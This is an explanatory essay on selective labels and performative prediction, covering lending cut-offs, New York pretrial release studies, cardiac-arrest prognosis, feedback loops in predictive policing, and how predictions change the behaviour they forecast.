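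An important part of the problem is that outcomes depend partly on chance. If all applicants of one kind repaid and all applicants of another kind defaulted, one loan to each kind would be enough to tell them apart. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove a more general result for a learner that sees the right answer only when it makes a prediction. If the answers follow a fixed rule that is not too complex, its mistakes and its needless abstentions can both shrink toward zero as a fraction of all cases. Lenders have no such rule to discover, because repayment also depends on chance events such as illness or the loss of a job.

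### Cut-offs that more data cannot correct

Most lenders score applicants individually and lend to those above a cut-off. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that such a rule can preserve a bad policy even if no one has hidden information and the lender has as many records as it likes. They measure a policy's value as the average over all applicants of

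π(x) × (P(x) − c)

where π(x) is the chance that an applicant with features x gets a loan, P(x) is the chance that he would repay it, and c is the break-even rate, which is 0.6 for the invented lender. The best policy, leaving fairness requirements aside, is to lend whenever P(x) is at least c. But the lender's records contain each kind of applicant in proportion to π(x), and where π(x) is zero they contain no outcomes at all.

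Suppose the lender has always required a credit score of 650, although lending would be profitable down to 600. It uses its records of past loans to compare the two cut-offs. Every borrower in those records scored at least 650, so both cut-offs would have accepted all of them and show the same profit. The lender therefore has no evidence for lowering its cut-off. But if borrowers scoring between 650 and 660 have a bad year, it does have evidence for raising the cut-off to 660. It would then stop lending to that group and get no new records that could show the bad year was an exception.

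Kilbertus and colleagues prove in general that if the old policy shut out a group worth lending to, at least one rule that scores as well as possible on that policy's records is worse than the best available rule. They do not prove that the lender must choose the worse rule. If repayment falls only slowly as scores fall, a model might extend that trend below 650 and correctly recommend a lower cut-off. But the lender can't check this extrapolation against the records, and it becomes more doubtful the more the excluded people differ from the accepted ones. If the old policy rejected everyone from one ethnic group, the records contain no outcomes for that group.

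Their own remedy is to accept some applicants at random. All of this assumes that applicants keep behaving as before. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) drops that assumption.

### Strict and lenient judges

When many people make the same kind of decision, some accept more cases than others, and their extra acceptances reveal outcomes that a stricter colleague's rejections would have hidden. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues used these differences to build a method called *contraction*, which they tested on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

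Two hypothetical judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss theirs. To compare a model with the strict judge, the analyst uses it to select the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. If 7 of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, the model matches the strict judge's 80 releases with 11 missed court dates instead of 14. The analyst doesn't have to guess what the defendants jailed by the model would have done if released, because the lenient judge released all of them.

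Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and faced a decision about release. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear from age, current charges and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

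That alone doesn't prove that judges misjudged the risk, because they might have thought jailing people was harmful enough to justify the releases. If so, the additional defendants jailed by stricter judges should mainly be the riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The additional defendants jailed by the second group could all have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. The rest were spread across people with lower predicted risk.

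| Starting from the most lenient judges | Extra defendants jailed, in percentage points | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| What the second group of judges did | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Model, jailing as many people | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Model, achieving the same reduction | 2.8 | 9.9% |

These figures assume that lenient and strict judges heard similar cases, and that lenient judges were no better than strict ones at using information missing from the records. The courts did not assign cases by lottery, but within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. To test the second assumption, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by lenient judges and applied it to those released by stricter judges. Its predictions were about right. If the lenient judges had been better at using unrecorded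 information, the defendants they released would have been safer than others with similar records, and the model would have predicted too little risk for those released by stricter judges.

They also found signs that the details judges saw beyond the records hurt their decisions more than they helped. They trained a second model to predict the judges' choices from the recorded facts, and releasing people in the order of its predictions gave better results than the judges achieved. The tattoo problem is real in principle, but in New York the unrecorded details seem to have been mostly noise.

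The study's best-known numbers depend on a stronger assumption. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimate that a model deciding all the cases could have reduced failures to appear, which they call crime, by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Such a model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants who had similar records. They also assumed that judges would follow the model every time.

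To test how much its results depended on the filled-in outcomes, the 2017 working paper assumed the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed would certainly miss court if released. The model still achieved 58% of the estimated reduction in crime, or about 14% less crime, and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were recorded. The evidence that the model ranked risk better than the judges is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 41.9% reduction in jailing, which depends on assumed outcomes for people no one released.

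Contraction can't test decisions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and those judges jailed 17% of defendants. If every judge in the city had jailed everyone with a certain tattoo, comparing the judges with one another wouldn't show whether they were right.

### How much the missing outcomes could matter

An analyst who has no lenient judges to compare can still work out how wrong the missing outcomes could make him. The share of all New York defendants who would miss court if judges released everyone is

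(share released × failure rate among the released) + (share jailed × failure rate among the jailed).

Only the last of these four numbers is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 100%. If it is 0%, the total is 0.736 × 15.2%, or about 11%. If it is 100%, the total is that 11% plus the 26.4% who were in jail, or about 38%. The width of this range equals the share of cases with hidden outcomes, however many defendants the data cover. The econometrician Charles Manski began developing this way of reasoning in the late 1980s.

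To get a single number instead of a range, the analyst must assume something about the refused cases. Liu and colleagues show that two conditions are enough. The first is that among people with the same recorded features, those with hidden outcomes resemble those with visible ones, which rules out unrecorded differences like the tattoo. The second, *overlap*, is that every kind of case has some chance of each decision, so that its outcome is sometimes seen. The analyst can then give extra weight to the outcomes of people who were accepted even though their chance of acceptance was low.

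Overlap fails wherever decision-makers all agree. For these cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating the consistent decision as if it were the missing outcome. If every experienced caseworker turns away a certain kind of case, the model learns to do so too. This is sensible if the caseworkers agree because they know something, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the model learns that prejudice. The records can't show which is true, because they contain no outcomes for the cases that were turned away.

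The analyst often does not need a single number, because every value in the range leads to the same choice. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper. The lender accepted 90, of whom 20 repaid and 70 defaulted, and refused the other 10. If it predicts that all 100 would default, it is wrong about at most 30 of them, the 20 who repaid and up to 10 of those it refused. If it predicts that all 100 would repay, it is wrong about at least the 70 who defaulted. The lender can therefore reject the second prediction without knowing whether the 10 it refused would have repaid.

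Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to comparisons of whole algorithms. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications, and fairness by how similar two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. For some existing algorithms, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This matters in American employment law, where a hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. A regulator could establish that a better procedure exists without knowing how rejected candidates would have performed. For other algorithms, it is impossible to tell whether a better alternative exists without the missing outcomes.

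Missing outcomes make rare, severe losses harder to rule out than a high average loss. Suppose a bank refused 10% of applicants and can lose no more than the full amount of each loan. The missing outcomes can then change its average loss across all applicants by at most 10 percentage points. But the bank may also want to know its average loss on the worst 5% of loans, a measure called conditional value at risk. That 5% could consist entirely of refused applicants who would have repaid nothing, so the bank's records can't rule out a total loss in that group, however small the recorded losses were. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the exact lowest and highest values this measure could take. It also calculates how much that range would shrink if the bank learned particular missing outcomes, so that a bank with a limited budget can choose the ones that reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

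### Forecasting recovery after cardiac arrest

In intensive care, a prediction that a patient won't recover can lead to the death that seems to confirm it. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they expect no recovery and withdraw it, the patient dies, and no one finds out whether he would have woken. The hospital records the death, which looks like an ordinary outcome, so the missing information is harder to notice than the blank in a lender's file on a refused applicant.

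*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, the recorded outcome did not show whether they could have recovered, usually because of a decision to limit treatment or an intervening problem such as multiple organ failure. By Manski's reasoning, if the analyst assumes nothing about those 1,429, the possible values for the share of patients who would have recovered with continued treatment span a range 57 percentage points wide.

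Researchers have often counted patients whose doctors stopped treatment as failures to recover. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. It will predict a poor outcome for patients whose treatment doctors would have stopped, and if doctors follow its predictions, the resulting deaths will make those predictions look correct.

Leaving those patients out also limits the model, which then learns about recovery only from patients whose treatment ran its course. Shen and colleagues instead used assessments from an earlier clinical study, in which three to five experts read the case summary of each patient whose chance of recovery was uncertain. The experts estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven categories that ran from no chance to more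 likely than not. The researchers tested models against recorded outcomes for patients whose outcomes were informative, and separately against the experts' estimates for the rest.

Some models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, usually giving higher scores to those who recovered than to those who did not, so a standard test would not have distinguished between the models. But they gave substantially different chances of recovery to patients whose outcomes were uncertain. This difference could affect whether a patient lives, because doctors and families may consider stopping treatment when the chance of recovery is very low, and a few percentage points can matter near that point. When the researchers adjusted their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

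That trade-off does not show which version is better. The experts' estimates are also guesses, and Shen and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. The experts trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who seem hopeless, so they may have seen few such patients given time to recover. If that has made them too pessimistic, a model that agrees with them will be too. Hospitals and physicians differ in when they stop treatment, which suggests a comparison like the one between strict and lenient judges. But patients are not randomly assigned to hospitals, and a hospital that continues treatment longer may also differ in the care it gives.

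## Why do crime records drift away from crime when they direct the patrols?

A police force that patrols wherever its records show the most crime has a selective labels problem much like the lender's. If an offence happens where no officer is present and no resident reports it, the police have no record of it. Unlike a lender, which knows which applicants it refused, the police do not know which offences they missed, so a street full of unrecorded crime looks the same on a crime map as a safe one. If they use the map to plan the next day's patrols, they will keep away from that street and continue to miss the crime there.

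*Predictive policing* uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The best-known system for forecasting places is PredPol, from an American company of the same name that published its algorithm. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each small area has a steady background rate of crime, and every recorded incident adds an increase to the predicted rate there that fades over time. Officers then give extra attention to the areas with the highest predictions.

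*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *discovered incidents*, which officers find where the system sent them, from *reported incidents*, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the patrols went. If the system learns from these alone, it can enter a runaway feedback loop, in which records from past patrols lead it to send more and more patrols to the same places, whatever the true crime rates.

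### An urn full of crime records

The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball in an urn stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends him to A and a black one to B, so a district with 70% of the records gets 70% of the visits on average.
2. He discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
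3. If he discovers one, he adds a ball of that district's colour. He adds nothing for the other district, because he wasn't there to look.

The police in this model want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. They have an advantage over any real force, because the officer detects crime equally well in every district and records it accurately.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, so each should get half the patrols. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first discovery is in A, then A has two of the three balls and gets two thirds of the visits, which makes the next discovery twice as likely to come from A as from B. Later discoveries change A's share less because the urn is fuller, so the share eventually settles, but early luck has a large effect on its final value.

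A's long-run share of the patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the share will typically settle within about 11 percentage points of one half. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A will very probably end up with between 58% and 65% of the patrols, although it has only half the crime. The police would see nothing wrong, because about the same share of the crimes they discovered would be in A. An officer who chose his district by tossing a fair coin each day would find that the crime rates were equal.

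If a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, B has 11/21 of the crime and should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all of them. When B has half the balls, it gets half the visits and supplies 52.4% of the new balls. When it has 60% of the balls, it supplies 62.3% of the new ones, and when it has 90%, 90.8%. B's share of the new records is always a little higher than its share of the old ones, so its share can't settle below 100%.

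The proof concerns the very long run, so a police chief cannot tell from it alone whether to expect trouble this year or in several centuries. Leaving luck aside, if each district started with 100 balls, B's share would take about 370 years to rise from 50% to 60% with one visit a day. The share moves faster if the districts differ more or if old records expire. PredPol suggested training its model on two to five years of records, so a real system might drift much sooner than an urn that keeps every ball.

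### Drug arrests in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took the numbers for their simulations from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where people in the city used drugs. Lum and Isaac made the estimate by applying rates of drug use from a national health survey to a synthetic population with Oakland's demographic make-up. In 2010, police made most of their drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city.

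Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the arrest records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm had learned where the police used to make arrests, which was enough to produce this result without feedback.

To study feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records for the following days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere then kept growing. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could develop but not how strong it would be in Oakland. The estimates of drug use are also uncertain, because national rates may not fit one city and some people conceal drug use in surveys. But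 the estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

For their urn, Ensign and colleagues chose the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. They set the true rates at Lum and Isaac's estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so the busier district should get

3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7%

of the patrols. They also gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system with a limited memory. When the urn counted only discovered incidents, the simulated share converged to 100%.

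A second test paired the busiest district with one chosen at random, which had seven recorded incidents. Estimated drug use in the random district was 2.36 incidents a day, so the busiest district should have received 61% of the patrols. It had 99% of the records before the simulation began, and its share again rose to 100%. The loop could add little to this imbalance, because years of uneven policing can leave records almost as lopsided as a runaway loop would make them.

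PredPol's own algorithm gave less regular results than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues ran 300 simulations of a year each, retraining the algorithm every simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents and sending patrols in proportion to its predictions. The districts' shares of patrols varied wildly from run to run and did not settle on the correct figure. Patrols therefore depended heavily on chance, which is a different failure from steadily abandoning one district.

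### What residents' reports change

Most police forces also learn from residents who call them, and those calls come from both districts whichever one the officer visited. Let x be the busier district's share of patrols, and let w be the weight that the system gives to reported incidents, with the remaining 1 − w going to discovered ones. On an average day in the Oakland example, the urn gains

- 3.69 × [(1 − w)x + w] balls for the busier district, and
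- 2.82 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w] balls for the quieter one.

The share stops changing when x equals the busier district's part of this total. This gives a quadratic equation, which Ensign and colleagues solve in general form. The results below come from putting the Oakland rates into their equation, assuming that no records expire, and do not appear in their paper.

| Weight on residents' reports | Busier district's long-run share of patrols |
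|---|---|
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 0% | 100% |

With half the weight on reports, the error is only about three percentage points. Ensign and colleagues' simulation with equal weights also came much closer to the correct share than the one without reports. As the weight shrinks, reports from the quieter district do less to keep patrols going there, and the runaway loop returns. Any weight above zero eventually removes the influence of the starting records, although this may take a long time if the weight is very small. Reports can do this because they carry information that does not depend on the patrols.

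The proportion of a real force's data that comes from its own patrols therefore matters a great deal. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of reported crimes come to the police from victims or witnesses, and about 6% from officers at the scene. If the Oakland records had that 80-to-6 mix, the equation would put the busier district's share at about 57%, which is almost exactly right.

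Drug use usually has no victim who wants to call the police, so most records of it come from officers who went looking, but burglary victims have a reason to call whether or not a patrol is nearby. The Oakland simulations therefore concern the kind of crime most likely to produce a loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, note that PredPol has said it uses neither drug offences nor arrests for its predictions. They also note that the makers of a rival system, HunchLab, said they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime.

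### When some victims stay silent

That defence works only if victims are equally likely to report crime everywhere. People may stay silent because they fear reprisals, know the offender or expect the police to dismiss the matter. Suppose residents of Oakland's busier district reported only half as many incidents as the model assumes, while residents of the quieter one reported all of theirs. A force that relied entirely on reports would send the busier district 40% of its patrols when it should send 57%. If the force gave equal weight to incidents its officers discovered, the share would rise to 44%. Officers' discoveries can thus partly correct for residents' silence, so discarding them all is not always an improvement.

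Akpinar and colleagues studied a realistic version of this problem with figures from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents, asking whether they have been victims of crime and, if so, whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of respondents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across 19 districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

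The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting. Multiplying its population by these rates gives about 90,000 victims but fewer than 12,000 reports. Kennedy, a larger district, had about 141,000 victims and 40,000 reports. Kennedy had 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén, but a system that counted reports would estimate that it had 3.4 times as much crime.

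Akpinar and colleagues used the survey to simulate six years of crime and then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, the models picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares of the city where they expected the most crime.

The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of squares in each district. The one trained on reports chose only 20% as many as it should have in Usaquén, and 126% as many in Kennedy. Its standard for calling a square a hot spot also varied by district. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported crimes, a square needed on average at least 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would choose it. A much simpler model, which averaged past crime in each square, made similar errors.

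These errors did not grow from day to day, because no patrols added to the records in the simulation. The police would send officers to the wrong places even without a feedback loop, so a model trained on reports can be badly wrong although it is safe from the runaway mechanism.

Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predicted crime by the share of crimes that victims there reported, which the survey had measured. This made the predicted number of hot spots in each district more accurate. But the adjusted predictions often missed the right squares within a district, because the adjustment raised every prediction there by the same factor. To do better, the police would need separate reporting rates for hundreds of small areas, and few cities have reliable figures even for whole districts.

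The police also cannot safely guess which neighbourhoods have the lowest reporting rates. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. The same body of research does not consistently link poorer neighbourhoods with less reporting. A correction based on the assumption that poor or Black neighbourhoods report less could make the forecasts worse.

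Patrols may also affect reporting, which would restore the feedback loop. If officers treat residents harshly, residents may stop calling them, and reports will fall as complaints did after the governor's arrests. Or residents may find it easier to report a theft when an officer is nearby. The urn equation assumes that neither happens. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that their proposed repair, which discards some discovered incidents from heavily patrolled districts, might not work without it.

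### What police saw in Los Angeles

The most direct field evidence comes from a randomised trial that the Los Angeles Police Department ran in three of its divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a division's patrol officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, and instructions to visit them when they had time. The map came at random from either PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

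*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. It found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests did not change significantly in two divisions and may have fallen slightly in the third.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Reported crime there was also higher on those days, which Brantingham and his colleagues attribute to better forecasts. Arrests per reported crime were about the same as on other days in two divisions (5.6% against 7.0%, and 10.7% against 10.3%) and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%), so the increase in reported crime can account for the extra arrests. But this adjustment assumes that crime reports are a fair measure of crime, and the simulation of Bogotá casts doubt on that assumption.

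The trial only compared the algorithm with analysts, so if both sent officers to the same neighbourhoods for the same bad reasons, the ethnic make-up of arrests would not differ. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, disclose that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

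The trial also could not have revealed a slow feedback loop. No division took part for more than eight months, and each was randomly assigned one of the two kinds of map each day, so any distortion in the records from the algorithm's days could have affected the analyst's next map as well. The algorithm also learned from reported burglaries and car crime, so the extra arrests did not feed back into it. If the department had trained it on arrests, the doubling of arrests inside the boxes would have confirmed its predictions because of where the police went. The trial is good evidence that one system trained on reported crime did not change whom the police arrested over a few months, but it is not evidence against what Ensign and colleagues proved about discovered incidents.

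The Los Angeles trial does give evidence on another of the urn's assumptions, that patrols leave the amount of crime unchanged. At the average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter crime, officers will find less of it where they go most, which could slow the loop. A 7.4% reduction would not stop the loop in the Oakland example, because the busier district's 3.69 daily incidents would fall to 3.42, still well above the quieter district's 2.82.

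Evidence from other American cities is mixed. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols guided by predictions reduced crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in places forecast to have a temporary flare-up and by 24% in chronic hot spots. Akpinar and colleagues, who summarise both trials, report that Pittsburgh's officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of the hot spots. So few arrests could hardly have distorted the crime records. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a paper on the Pittsburgh experiment, argues that police presence affects reports of the offences used in the experiment less than it affects reports of other crimes.

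Commercial systems have had few independent checks because the companies have not published their raw data (The Markup, 2021). Researchers still depend largely on simulations to study the effect of long use in a real city.

### Simulating a whole city

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations with crime records from Baltimore, Maryland, to compare PredPol's algorithm with two versions of ordinary *hot spots policing*, which sends officers to places where past crimes cluster. One version used the past month of crime records, and the other used a longer history.

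In the simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together detected 75% of crimes. In half the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes, at the same rate everywhere. The researchers retrained each model every day for 300 days and varied the number of officers and the types of crime.

All three methods could develop feedback loops, so a police force would not necessarily avoid the problem by going back to simpler maps. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and it generally spread patrols most fairly over the 300 days. But its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in every setting, usually faster than with the other methods, so the fairness ranking might reverse with longer use.

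The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the model learned from. PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it learned from all crimes. The racial gap also sometimes narrowed for a while as new crime patterns drew patrols elsewhere, which can't happen in an urn model with fixed crime rates.

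Real police deployments in Baltimore might have produced different results. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, and ignored both deterrence and differences in reporting between neighbourhoods. If past policing had already skewed the records, the simulation started from inaccurate data and measured only how much further the models drifted from it.

### Predictive policing in 2026

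Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and its police chief cited the budget pressures of the pandemic. WIRED reported in 2023 that the company, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of that year. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

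Police and governments are still trying to forecast crime. In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot project to forecast crime patterns and help place patrols, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report on AI in policing. Other American systems select people instead of places. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse financial records and other data to choose drivers for local police to pull over. If those units learn from the resulting searches, they also have a selective labels problem.

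In Britain, the Home Office launched a national centre called PoliceAI in June 2026, with £75 million over three years. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* sets out the centre's priorities for its first year, which are mostly handling evidence and countering AI-enabled crime, such as deepfakes. They do not include choosing where officers patrol. A separate government project, described in Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*, is closer to PredPol. It is a planned map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would predict theft, antisocial behaviour, knife crime and violent crime. The risk of a loop will differ between those categories. Police hear about thefts mainly from victims, but they find many illegally carried knives by searching people, so what they find depends on where they choose to search.

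## What happens when people change in response to a prediction?

The officer in the urn model changed only the records of crime. If patrols also change how much crime happens or how much of it residents report, the police forecast alters what it is meant to predict. Whether retraining can fix this depends on whether the model's predictions can eventually match the behavior of people who are reacting to its last version.

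Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, formalised this problem in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" such as "I apologise" performs an act instead of describing one.

### From a model to the data it produces

Textbook machine learning assumes that records come from one fixed distribution, or pattern of cases and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) is the distribution that appears once that model is in use. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants change whatever counts against them in the model, such as their number of credit lines, without becoming any more likely to repay.

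A *loss*, ℓ, scores the model's error on a single case z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the data. An engineer who tests a new model on last year's records is measuring its loss on data that the old model helped produce, rather than on the data that would result from using the new one.

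"The best model" can therefore mean two things. A model is at a stable point if, on the data that its use produces, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

The basic framework assumes that people's reactions to a model do not depend on earlier models. That is doubtful for people who fear the police, because they may stay silent long after the police have gone.

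### A forecast of complaints

Suppose that half of a country's citizens have a grievance, and that all of them would voice it if nobody threatened them. Each month an office forecasts the share of citizens who will complain, f, and the government sends out police in proportion to the forecast. The police frighten some people into silence, so the share who complain is

0.5 − 0.4f

In the first month the forecast is zero, so there are no extra police, and half the citizens complain. The office retrains by using the latest share of citizens who complained as its next forecast. A forecast of 0.5 brings out enough police to reduce complaints to 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 then leads to complaints of 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 leads to 0.348. The forecast settles at 0.5/1.4, or about 0.357, where the share of citizens who complain equals the forecast.

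This is a stable point. The forecast is now right every month, so an engineer who checks it against the complaints will find nothing to correct. But half the citizens still have a grievance, so a minister who reads the forecast as a measure of discontent is wrong by 14 percentage points. Retraining has eliminated the error in predicting complaints but not the error in judging grievances, which the office could not measure.

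The optimum is slightly worse for the citizens. Suppose the office scores each citizen 1 if he complains and 0 if he does not, and wants to minimize the average squared difference between that score and the forecast.

| | Forecast | Citizens who complain | Aggrieved citizens who stay silent, as a share of all citizens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5000 |
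| Stable point | 35.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimum | 38.9% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 0.2278 |

If p is the share who complain, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even if the forecast equals p, because the office can't tell which citizens will complain. It is greatest when half of them do and falls as complaints become rarer. At the optimum, the forecast is 4.4 percentage points too high, which adds 0.0020 to the error, but the extra police make complaints rarer, which subtracts 0.0038. If a government told its engineers only to minimise forecasting error, and they knew exactly how citizens react, it would therefore end up with more police and fewer complaints than if they simply retrained the model.

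Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the prediction is self-fulfilling, and the optimal model again reduces its error partly by changing the outcomes. Suppose that two groups of people would repay their loans 60% and 40% of the time if the lender made no prediction, and that each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, while the actual rates are 63.3% and 36.7%. Its predictions are more extreme than the actual rates because pushing the groups further apart makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

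A designer could add a penalty for citizens' silence to the loss function. But to calculate the penalty, the office would need to know how many citizens have a grievance, and its complaint records do not contain that number.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε × β / γ < 1

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. It limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The paper measures the movement with the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil. In the complaint example, raising the forecast by 10 points silences 4% of citizens, so ε is 0.4.
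- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can call for a big correction to the model. For squared error it is 2.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. In a steep bowl the lowest point is hard to move, while in a nearly flat one a small shift in the data can move it a long way. For squared error γ is also 2.

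The ratio in the complaint example is therefore 0.4, so each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most 0.4 times its previous value. In this example the reduction is to exactly 0.4 times, and the successive distances are 0.357, 0.143, 0.057, 0.023 and 0.009.

Retraining can fail if the reaction is too strong. Suppose the police are more frightening, so the share who complain is 0.5 − 1.2f, or zero if that would be negative. The ratio is now 1.2. There is still a stable point at 0.227, but an office that starts from zero will never reach it. Its forecasts will alternate between 0.5 and 0, so the government will fill the streets with police one month and withdraw them the next.

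Sometimes no stable point exists. In an adaptation of another of the paper's examples, the government calls out the army whenever the office forecasts that at least half the citizens will complain, and everybody complains unless the army is out. A forecast of 50% or more therefore leads to no complaints, and a lower one leads to everybody complaining, so no forecast can come true. Cut-offs like this are common in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, and the pupils' actual chance jumps at that cut-off.

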